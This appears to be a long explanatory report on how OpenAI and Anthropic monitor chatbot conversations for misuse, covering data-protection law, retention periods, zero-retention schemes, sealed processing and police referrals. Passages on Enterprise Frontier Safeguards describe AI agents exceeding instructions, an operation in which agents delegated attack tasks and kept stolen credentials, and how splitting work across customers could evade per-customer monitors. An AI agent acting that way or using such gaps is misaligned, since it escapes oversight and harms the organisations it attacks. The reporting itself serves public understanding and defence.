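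The second premise is doubtful because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all monitor for abuse, and running a capable open-weight model at home takes skill and expensive equipment. Users can still choose between providers. One interviewee in *Engagement-Optimized Care* used Claude almost exclusively for questions about mental health and wellness, partly because of Anthropic's data protections. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports that 21 interviewees who used chatbots for mental health support tended to think the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. They also saw chatbots as cheaper and more accessible than therapy, so some may have had little alternative.

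Consent is a poor justification for monitoring, partly because providers could not give users much more choice about it, since scammers would be the first to opt out. Consent also does not cover people who never saw the terms, such as a lawyer's client or a journalist's source. A better justification is that monitoring protects victims of fraud and attacks. This argument does not depend on the user's agreement, but the provider must show that the monitoring is necessary and that the intrusion is proportionate to the harm.

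### What European law requires

Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and Britain has kept a similar law. According to *How do we use profiling tools lawfully?*, guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, consent is unlikely to suit safety profiling because users seldom have a free choice about it, though tools such as tracking cookies can be an exception. A company can rely on legal obligation only for what it must do to comply with the law. For the rest, the usual basis is "legitimate interests", which requires a legitimate aim, a need for the data and a judgement that users' interests do not outweigh the company's. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), since replaced, relied on legitimate interests and legal obligation for investigating abuse.

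The ICO gives the example of a gaming service that wants to use data such as how many friend requests an account sends to detect and ban bots that send phishing scams. The service finds that waiting for users' reports would catch fewer bots, and later. It explains the detection tool to users, adds human review and appeals, and runs the tool only where bots cause harm. In this example, the balance favours the service.

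A chatbot provider has a harder case to make, because conversations are more intimate than friend requests. It also cannot rely on legitimate interests if a less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the same result. In the experiment by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, a monitor without memory across accounts caught most attacks, and one with such memory caught somewhat more. The provider would have to argue that catching the extra attacks justifies comparing everybody's requests, which is easier for extortion than for spam.

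The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines in September 2025 that cover voluntary searches for illegal content. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran (2025) reports that the board considers legitimate interests the most suitable legal basis for these searches. The draft calls the interest in finding such content legitimate, "in particular" where it could spread to the public. The platform regulation scholars Husovec and Keller (2025) asked the board to delete "in particular" so that nobody could read the sentence as approving scans of private messages. A conversation with a chatbot is much closer to a private message than to a public post. Providers also look for legal conduct, such as needless cruelty to a model, which the board's reasoning about illegal content does not cover.

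According to LexBlog, the board also expects companies to formally assess the risks to users when detection involves scoring people and monitoring them systematically. In Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, the Data Protection Commission reviews AI products before launch. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes these reviews as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries, so the commission can influence how a provider designs its monitoring without ruling on whether the monitoring is lawful.

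The GDPR's purpose limitation rule also prevents a provider from collecting data for one purpose and reusing it for an incompatible one. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to train its safety models on flagged conversations even if the user had not opted in to training. Training a fraud detector on suspected fraud is close to the original purpose, but training a general chatbot on the same conversations would be much harder to justify. Anthropic first separated the conversations from the user's ID, which reduced the risk to users, but the data was not anonymous because the company could restore the link to enforce its rules.

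Data minimisation requires a provider to use no more data than it needs for its purpose. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and have duties of confidentiality. However, a reviewer who sees only the flagged excerpt is more likely to uphold a false flag. A provider could reconcile accuracy with minimisation by showing the reviewer the excerpt first and opening more of the user's history only if it could change the decision.

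Companies need a second justification, in addition to the legal basis, to process sensitive data, which includes information about health, religion, politics and sex life. The ICO advises companies to identify this justification even if they are unsure whether users' content includes such data. A chatbot provider has little reason to be unsure, because many conversations mention the user's health. British law lists 23 kinds of substantial public interest that may qualify, including the prevention of unlawful acts. In the EU, a public-interest justification has to rest on EU or national law, so it can vary between countries. Separate restrictions on criminal-offence data can apply when a company finds that a user seems to be committing a crime.

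Britain has since relaxed the test so that companies pursuing certain "recognised legitimate interests", including national security, no longer have to weigh their interests against the user's, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan (2026). The statute also lists detecting and preventing crime, so a provider looking for fraud in Britain may need to show only that its monitoring is necessary. A provider looking for rudeness to a chatbot would still have to weigh the user's interests.

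Under these laws, users can object to processing based on legitimate interests. The provider may continue if it has compelling grounds, which would probably include stopping serious abuse. According to the law firm BCLP, users in Britain may also be able to obtain the information a profiling tool has generated about them. The patient with violent thoughts could then ask whether the provider had scored them as dangerous.

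### The thinner American rules

American law protects that patient much less. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not a company that searches its own service. No general federal law like the GDPR requires a provider to name a legal basis for its monitoring or show that the monitoring is necessary. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, so a provider that describes its monitoring accurately avoids much of the risk of FTC action. California gives residents the right to see and delete their data, but lets companies keep what they need for security.

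Federal wiretapping law may not protect users either. Some American legal scholars argue that a scan is not an interception if it leaves no record of what was said, because nobody could learn the contents. Most account-level monitoring does leave records, but the provider could argue that it is a party to the conversation, and federal law generally allows a party to record a conversation.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* points out that the laws protecting what patients tell licensed clinicians do not apply to chatbots. The law requires a therapist to keep what a patient says confidential, with exceptions such as a serious threat to someone else. A patient who tells a chatbot the same things depends mainly on the provider's own policy to keep them private.

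## How long data is kept, and who can read it

The patient therefore depends on the provider's decisions about how long to store the conversation and who can read it. Monitoring gives the provider a reason to store more. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system that retains no data cannot detect behaviour over time. But the provider does not have to keep the full text.

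### What a monitor has to remember

A user might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats this example from Axios' coverage. If the provider has kept both conversations in full, a system can read them together, a better classifier can recheck them later, and a reviewer can see the exact words. Full text is also what a thief, a court or a prying employee would find most useful.

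The provider could keep only classifier scores, which are a few numbers for each exchange. Scores are enough to catch someone who sends thousands of variations of a forbidden request, because many will score high. In the software example, both conversations would probably score low, and nothing in the scores would connect them. The provider also couldn't apply an improved classifier to the old conversations, and a user who disputed a score would have no text to cite.

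A summary keeps more of the meaning. "Asked how to find flaws in a named company's software" would still look suspicious next to the later question. But a summary omits details that the summarising model rated as unimportant, and these might include the user's statement that the company had hired them to test the software. A summary can also reveal as much as the original.

Hashes reveal the least about a text, but they also miss the most matches, because changing one word produces a different hash. They could have linked the accounts in the Alibaba-affiliated copying campaign, which all used the same prompt, but they would not link the two conversations about software. Someone who has the hash of a short text may also be able to work out the text by guessing, as with hashed email addresses.

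Providers can combine these methods, for example by keeping text for weeks and scores for years.

### Current retention periods

The table gives the main periods for Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Data | Usual period | Reasons for keeping it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer chats | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | A flag |
| Chats deleted from Claude in Slack | Up to 30 days | A flag |
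| Flagged prompts and replies, Claude in Slack | Up to 2 years | |
| Classifier scores for flagged prompts, Claude in Slack | Up to 7 years | |
| Business use of Anthropic's covered models | At least 30 days by default | Safety investigation or legal duty |
| Deleted ChatGPT chats | Up to 30 days | Security or legal duty |
| OpenAI's API monitoring logs, including classifier results | Up to 30 days | Legal duty, or protecting OpenAI's services or other people |
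| Conversations a developer stores through OpenAI's API | Until the developer deletes them | |

The retention periods for Claude in Slack come from Anthropic's *Data retention policy* for that app. The periods for ordinary consumer chats come from a less authoritative source, MPG One's *Does Anthropic Train on Your Data*, a company blog post that cites Anthropic's August 2025 announcement.

A flag can extend storage from 30 days to two years, so a false positive affects an innocent user's privacy even if it never leads to a ban. False flags build up with use, so many heavy users could have some data kept for two years. A fairer rule would restore the 30-day limit once a reviewer dismissed the flag.

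The provider can keep the scores for five years after it deletes the text. During that time it could still count an old score against a user, but nobody could check whether the score was right.

Some of the people who can read flagged material don't work for the provider. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* includes outside platforms that receive flagged content and keep samples of it during the review.

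### What zero data retention leaves behind

ZDR is meant for businesses that can't accept this storage. A customer needs the provider's approval, and the arrangement has exceptions at both companies.

When a customer is approved for zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI leaves their prompts and replies out of its monitoring logs and overrides any instruction in their software to store a reply. Some API features, including file storage and batch jobs, can still keep data under ZDR. OpenAI also keeps any uploaded image that it suspects of showing child sexual abuse, so that a person can review it.

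Even under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it can store prompts and replies where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. An employer with ZDR could truthfully tell its staff that Anthropic does not normally keep their messages, but Anthropic would still keep the classifier results for those messages.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. It began to require that all prompts to these models, and the models' replies, be stored for 30 days so that it could look for patterns across requests. The first covered models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as added on 31 August, and Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

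The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Businesses could keep zero data retention (ZDR) for older models, but had to turn on storage in any workspace that used a covered model. If a customer used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google held the stored text instead of Anthropic.

Anthropic has since weakened its published limits on employees reading the text, though its practice may not have changed. The June version of its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* said employees could open a conversation only if it was flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. Reviewers had to use tools that prevented copying and downloading. The current version gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when a review can occur, and no longer mentions those tools. Anthropic still promises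 a small group of approved reviewers and a log of every access, which the reviewers cannot alter.

Anthropic predicted in a risk report, quoted by Channel Insider, that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів*, reports that the rule angered some customers, particularly businesses that handle a lot of confidential data.

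Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes their reasons. A company that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers, change its contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Some companies must also follow rules on who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material or drug safety reports. These objections would hold even if Anthropic had good security and every reviewer were honest and careful, because a law firm, for example, would still be bound by its promise of confidentiality to its clients.

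Anthropic replied that businesses are among the victims. Some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen customer credentials, and this kind of misuse is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. This is a good argument for monitoring business accounts, but it doesn't settle who should hold the data.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system that it said would find patterns of misuse without giving up ZDR. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) set it directly against Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how Private Safety Processing works:

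1. A customer's request arrives, and OpenAI's existing checks screen it on its own.
2. The prompt and reply go into storage that the customer controls. In another version, OpenAI stores them in encrypted form and the customer holds the keys.
3. An automated system reads related exchanges together and looks for signs of misuse.
4. If it finds any, OpenAI receives the category of the suspected activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert.
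5. OpenAI decides from this signal whether to take enforcement action. The customer can investigate in its own records and may send OpenAI some of the text to support an appeal.

The third step requires readable text, so the stored exchanges have to be decrypted. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement whose machines do this or what prevents an employee from reading the text during decryption.

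Having no human reviewer at OpenAI also reduces accuracy. In the earlier example, human review raised precision from 8% to 62%. OpenAI would have to decide without that review unless the customer chose to share the text. Relying on the customer works well when the customer is a bank and the suspect is an employee or an intruder, since the bank wants to know the truth. But it works badly when the customer is the suspect, because an API customer like the one behind the Cambodian scam's chatbot would receive the full alert while OpenAI saw only a category and a severity.

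Gogia describes the dispute as one over who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case evidence and the provider to keep the alert. Gogia considers OpenAI's design feasible, because security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation, but thinks the hard part is verifying it.

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. Its API documentation now lists the system as available to approved customers and refers them to an appendix of that paper. The version called "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" uses storage that the customer controls, while "Private Retention" uses OpenAI's storage. OpenAI can impose Private Retention by telling a customer in writing that a certain model is no longer available to them with ZDR.

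A further arrangement, "Safety Retention", lets OpenAI keep flagged content and have people read it when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI's promise of zero data retention (ZDR) is therefore less absolute than it appeared in August, when it was contrasted with Anthropic's policy. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers, whereas Anthropic withdrew it from everyone using certain models.

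### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced a similar design. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the announcement as a retreat after businesses pushed back. Anthropic says it worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including eight members of a group for the security chiefs of large American banks. According to Help Net Security, those eight helped define who holds the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data.

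Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) also starts with the ordinary checks on each request. The prompts and replies then go to the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any flag to the customer, whose staff investigate.

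*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds details from the public beta, which opened in November. Each flag produces a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team can feed it into the software that collects its other security alerts, then look up the conversations in its own storage. The system is also meant to catch AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database the user never asked them to open. In such cases, the customer may be the only one who knows what the agent was supposed to do.

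On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company, rather than Anthropic, runs the monitoring safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment. Customers therefore have to trust Amazon or Google as well as the design of the system.

Each protection is also optional, so a customer can choose its own storage, its own keys, fully automated review, or any combination. An employee who hears that their company "uses EFS" therefore doesn't know whether Anthropic's reviewers are excluded.

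While Anthropic built the system, it let eligible businesses use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR for their internal applications. It kept the right to withdraw this permission, including in response to misuse. For part of the autumn, the patterns that had justified the 30-day rule in June went largely unmonitored for those customers, although checks on individual requests continued. Anthropic therefore did not treat 30 days' storage as essential for every customer. It may have judged that large, known companies posed little risk, or it may have accepted more risk to keep them as customers.

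| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's with the customer's keys | Customer's cloud account |
| What reads it | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud company |
| What the customer receives | Full alert | Safety Case without prompts or replies |
| What the provider's staff receive | Category and severity | No conversation content |
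| Who investigates | Customer | Customer |
| State in December 2026 | In the API documentation, for approved customers | Public beta; Microsoft's cloud still to come |

Both designs leave a gap in detection. Anthropic originally justified storage by saying it needed to compare activity across accounts. If each customer's text stays in that customer's cloud, a monitor may have access to all of one customer's sessions but be unable to compare their text with another customer's. Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If such attackers divided their work among keys stolen from several customers, each monitor might cover only a fragment of it. The providers could compare alerts, but a fragment may look too harmless to trigger one. Neither provider's announcement explains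 how it would deal with this.

### "Our staff cannot see it" and "our systems cannot see it"

OpenAI and Anthropic claim that their employees cannot see the text. A customer could easily mistake this for a promise that the companies' systems don't see it either. Neither company can promise that, because a system has to read the text to find the pattern.

How far that claim can be trusted depends on what stops employees from reading the data. A rule against looking is the weakest barrier, because a dishonest employee can break it and new management can change it. An access log that reviewers can't edit makes secret access harder, but only if somebody checks it. If the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider's staff can't open the stored copy, but they might still be able to read the text while it is decrypted for analysis.

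A trusted execution environment is designed to close that last gap. It is a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Before sending data, the customer's software can require an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program is running inside. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists such isolation and proof, along with restricted access for the provider's own operators, among the guarantees a provider would need to offer. Sai Deep Tetali, an engineer who leads work on similar infrastructure at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods give stronger guarantees than policy alone, but names appeals, incidents and software updates as remaining challenges.

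Updates are a problem because the proof covers one version of a program. If a provider changed its monitor to send out a sentence describing the conversation instead of a category, the new program would also pass the test if the customer's software accepted it. An independent reviewer would have to inspect each version.

WhatsApp has had such an inspection. Its owner, Meta, uses sealed processors to run AI features on private messages, and explained the design in *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which it has updated twice since. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the outside audit. Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems the auditors found before launch, partly fixed four, and deliberately left eight minor ones. One fault was that the attestation was not tied to a particular connection, so an attacker could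 have reused an old proof.

The auditors found 28 problems in Meta's system, even though its engineers had designed it for privacy. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a comparable audit of their new systems. Until they do, a bank can check that the logs are in its own cloud and that it holds the keys, but it has to trust what the provider says about how the text is handled during analysis.

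Even a perfect seal would protect users only from being read. The monitor could still flag a conversation by mistake, and the customer's own security team could then open it. An employee who asked a chatbot about depression on a work account might worry less about a stranger at Anthropic reading the conversation than about a colleague reading it.

### Consumers do not get these protections

Both systems are for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that nothing changes for people on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, who never had ZDR. Anthropic's design depends on the customer having a cloud account and staff to investigate flags.

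A practical reason for the difference is that a bank can investigate its employees, but a person with a private account can't credibly investigate themselves. If the provider sent its flags only to the account holder, a scammer would learn which messages to avoid.

That explains why consumers cannot review their own conversations, but not why their stored conversations need weaker protection. A provider could run its monitor in a sealed processor and let a person open only the flagged exchanges. WhatsApp's system shows that a company can offer sealed processing to ordinary users. Currently, a defence lawyer at a large firm may be able to prevent the provider from reading a client's account of a stabbing, while a lawyer who works alone on a consumer plan cannot.

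### What else can happen to stored data

Once a provider has stored conversations, others can seek them for purposes unrelated to misuse. In the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, the court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT's output logs as possible evidence, including conversations that users had deleted and OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that indefinite storage raised privacy, security and regulatory concerns, according to *OpenAI Retention And Safety Pressures*, a news digest.

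OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, and it returned to its usual deletion periods, but it still had to keep the conversations it had already set aside. The court later ordered it to give the newspaper's side a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Users who deleted a chat in June 2025 had done all the product allowed, but the chat could still remain in storage because of a dispute they had no part in.

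The order did not cover API customers with ZDR. A court can much more easily make a company preserve text it already has than text it never stores. This is the strongest practical argument for ZDR, because it doesn't depend on how trustworthy the provider is.

Governments can also demand stored data. OpenAI received 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, which is few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, though one request can cover several accounts. What governments can get depends largely on how long the provider keeps data. If a provider deletes a conversation after 30 days, police who ask for it in the sixth week will usually get nothing, but they may still get it two years later if a classifier flagged it.

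The government can still obtain text that is stored with the customer, but investigators have to go to the customer, who may be more willing to resist or at least more likely to know about the request. OpenAI's Private Retention is less clear. OpenAI said in August that its staff have no copy of the customer's keys, but its documentation excludes human review "unless required by applicable law". If staff cannot decrypt the text, they could not comply with a legal order to read it without the customer's help. OpenAI should explain whether it has a way to read the text or included the exception only as a legal precaution.

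Theft and software bugs can expose stored data without any legal process. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken names and email addresses of API users from Mixpanel, an analytics company OpenAI used. The attacker got no conversations because Mixpanel did not have any. Deleting text after 30 days similarly limits what a breach can expose.

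Providers may also want to train on flagged conversations, and Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to train its safety models on them. Under EFS, however, Anthropic does not use the stored text to train Claude or the classifiers. This protects a bank's secrets, but Anthropic cannot use the bank's false positives to correct the classifier that produced them unless the bank chooses to share them. Consumer conversations flagged by mistake can help improve the system for everyone, but they are stored longer and strangers may read them.

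## When providers report users to the police

A provider can report a user to the police, and share stored conversations, without being asked. It first has to distinguish between rule violations, worrying statements and credible threats. A rule violation is a breach of the provider's terms, and usually leads to an enforcement action. A worrying statement gives some reason to fear for somebody's safety, but not enough to conclude that the user will act. A threat is credible when there is evidence that the user intends to hurt someone and could do it.

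A spammer breaks the rules without threatening anyone. If a woman tells a chatbot that she could strangle her brother, that is a worrying statement at most, and most readers would take it as a figure of speech. If she adds that he gets home at six and that she has bought a rope, it begins to look like a credible threat, though she might still be writing dialogue for a play.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who later attacked Tumbler Ridge, a town in Canada. The systems look for misuse, including use that may further violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Human reviewers found that the user had broken the rules, and OpenAI banned the account. The reviewers also considered telling the police, but they did not find the "credible and imminent planning"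 that OpenAI then required for a referral, O'Leary told the Canadian government.

About a dozen employees reviewed the account. Some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. These details come from the *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm that was suing OpenAI over other deaths and looking for clients in the town. In her letter, O'Leary confirms the flag, the review and the ban, but does not mention the disagreement or quote the conversations, so outsiders cannot judge from it which side was right.

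On 10 February 2026, the attacker killed eight people, six of them children, and injured about 25 before taking her own life. She had used a second ChatGPT account that OpenAI's system failed to link to her banned one (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026).

There were other problems besides the threshold. The ban did nothing about the danger, and reviewers who did not know about the user's other account could not use what was in it. OpenAI may also have missed a chance to reconsider the case. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had refined its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", and that it would refer the banned account if it discovered it now. She does not mention anyone reviewing the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. If someone had, OpenAI might have reported this user before the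 attack, though nobody can know whether the police would then have prevented it.

### What OpenAI's criteria require

The wording of OpenAI's threshold for referring users to the police has hardly changed. Edelson quotes the policy in force at the time of the ban as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In its April 2026 statement on community safety, OpenAI still refers to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. But OpenAI has changed the evidence it will accept, and a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it can make a referral.

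Suppose a user writes every night for three weeks about hating his classmates and asks how quickly police arrived at past school shootings, but never names a school, a weapon or a date. Reviewers would probably have found no imminent planning under the old criteria, but under the new ones they could refer him to the police. They could also refer a frightened pupil who asks the same question after a shooting in the news, so more now depends on the reviewers' judgement.

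OpenAI investigates only a small number of cases in depth. Investigators assess the overall risk using "structured criteria", which OpenAI has not published, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI does not refer users to the police if they talk only about harming themselves, according to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese report on one of its referrals.

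Anthropic's rule is broader and vaguer. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), its privacy policy lets it share personal data with law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". The harm does not have to be imminent. Brinsa (2026) objects in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the rule explains what Anthropic may do, but not who decides, how quickly or against what threshold.

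### How many referrals there are

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Referrals have probably increased since OpenAI relaxed its criteria, but it gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so the increase can't be calculated from published figures.

The company also did not disclose which countries the reports went to, how many concerned a specific victim or how many led to an arrest. It says its referrals are disrupting violent plots and links to two news stories as support, one about a man in Brazil who denies guilt and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two cases out of 200 can show that some referrals lead to police action, but not how many were justified.

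OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The first should appear in early 2027 and cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. It would be even more useful to report outcomes, such as how many referrals led police to find a weapon, a victim who had already received threats, or nothing at all. Readers could then begin to estimate how often referrals are right.

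### Two OpenAI referrals

In the best-documented referral, a Florida man whose girlfriend left him in March 2026 told ChatGPT about the break-up and went on to describe killing her. According to 虎嗅网, he planned to wait with flowers in the car park of her gym and, if she would not take him back, to shoot her and then himself. OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations, human reviewers read them, and the company told the FBI.

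凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages in May. By then the threats extended to the woman's family. Officers visited her and learned that he had been harassing and threatening her in messages from a series of temporary phone numbers, and that she had kept screenshots.

In August, he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. The court withheld a formal finding of guilt, which spared him a felony conviction, and gave him eight years' probation. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* also reports two years of electronic monitoring. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer says he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). Nobody can say whether he would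 have attacked her, but the referral was well founded because the woman's screenshots independently confirmed that he was threatening her.

The Brazilian case is much less clear. Police in the state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer in June 2026 and accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The alleged motive was to avoid paying child support, according to Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026). OpenAI had told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. Rijo reports that the man's lawyer denies he is guilty. The published accounts don't settle whether the accusation is true, so the referral may have saved a child or led to an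 innocent man being held for almost two months.

### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic reported threats against its own staff and offices to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026. Five of these threats came from conversations with Claude or with the company's customer support service, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which relays police records obtained by the *San Francisco Standard*. In all five cases, Anthropic gave the police information that identified the user.

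In July, a user told Claude that they were taking 20 pounds of explosives to Anthropic's office that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic's analyst did not consider the threat credible because no attack had happened, but the company went to the police the next day. In August, another user wrote that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". He later said he had been joking. Anthropic banned him, and as of early September the police had not arrested him.

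A third user, in Oklahoma, was angry about a refund and wrote to customer support that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee ran a background check, found a history of violent crime and judged the threat credible, though Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man later said that Anthropic had been right to report him and that he still had his account. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, OpenAI banned the user but did not call the police. A provider can reasonably decide on bans and police reports separately, but it is odd to consider someone dangerous enough to report and still leave the account open, unless the aim is to keep monitoring it.

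The Florida woman who described Claude as a diary wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, a review team at Anthropic read the messages because of their severity and told law enforcement. Court records show that a felony charge was filed on 30 September, and the court set her arraignment for 2 November. Constantin's report includes no comment from the woman about whether she meant the threat.

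The charge falls under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The law applies to threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. A threat in a paper diary would be hard to prosecute under it, so the case may depend partly on Anthropic's staff being able to read flagged conversations. A person can break such a law without planning to carry out the threat, so a conviction would not by itself show that the threat was credible.

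On 24 November, a man in his forties in South Korea who disliked Claude's answers told it that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. The police identified him partly through his IP address, according to *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026). On 2 December, officers went to his home while a tactical unit stood by. They found nothing dangerous, accepted that he had been swearing in anger and closed the case, as *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (New Vision, 2026) also reports.

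If the threats had been real, these reports might often have come too late to stop an imminent attack. The police heard about the explosives a day after the user had promised to arrive with them. The August rifle message was sent on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic reported it the following Tuesday morning. In the Korean case, eight days passed between the message and the police visit. Lowering the threshold would not make reports faster, and would slow them further if reviewers had more cases to read.

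Anthropic also has a conflict of interest when it judges threats against itself. Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, accuses the company of a "pre-crime" approach. He quotes its statement to the *Wall Street Journal* that it tracks concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", and connects this with its monitoring of activists and protests. The danger to staff is real, however. Brinsa notes that in August, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed. A company facing such threats has good reason to report them, but an outside reviewer would be better able than its own security team to notice if it began to treat angry critics as dangerous.

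### Half of a conversation

In both the Florida and Brazilian cases, the police reportedly received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian man's lawyer has made this part of the defence. An officer in Florida who read the messages noticed that the replies were missing, but thought the messages showed repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

The model's replies can change what a user's message means. "In the car park, after her class" is alarming alone, but harmless if ChatGPT had just asked where the villain of a story should wait. A long exchange may also begin with an instruction to play a part, and the user's later messages may make sense only alongside the model's. Even if the conversation was not fiction, the replies would show whether the model discouraged the user or kept asking for details that he might not otherwise have given.

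ChatGPT's missing replies matter less when other evidence confirms the threat. The Florida man had sent threats directly to his former girlfriend, so the replies could hardly excuse the stalking. Rijo mentions no similar messages to the alleged victims in the Brazilian case, so the lawyer's complaint is stronger there unless the police found other evidence.

It would be better for a provider to send police the complete relevant exchange, including the model's replies, and leave out unrelated conversations. A provider could argue that sending only the user's messages limits disclosure to what the emergency requires, but the replies reveal little more about the user. Leaving them out also protects the provider, which may face a lawsuit if its model encouraged the plan. American police can seek a warrant for whatever the provider leaves out, but they may not have time if they must decide that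 day whether to visit someone.

Anthropic gave the police even less information about the man who claimed to have a rifle. It identified him but refused to show officers his messages, citing its internal policy, Boguslaw writes. The police had to rely on Anthropic's description of them.

### What the law permits and requires

American law generally allows a provider to report a threat but does not require it to. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what communications companies may reveal about their customers' messages, but a company may give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. 虎嗅网 points out that the Act sets no specific safety standard for these disclosures, so each company sets its own threshold. It is unsettled how far the Act, which was written for older services, applies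 to chatbots. If it does apply, Anthropic would need some other exception to report a danger to property alone.

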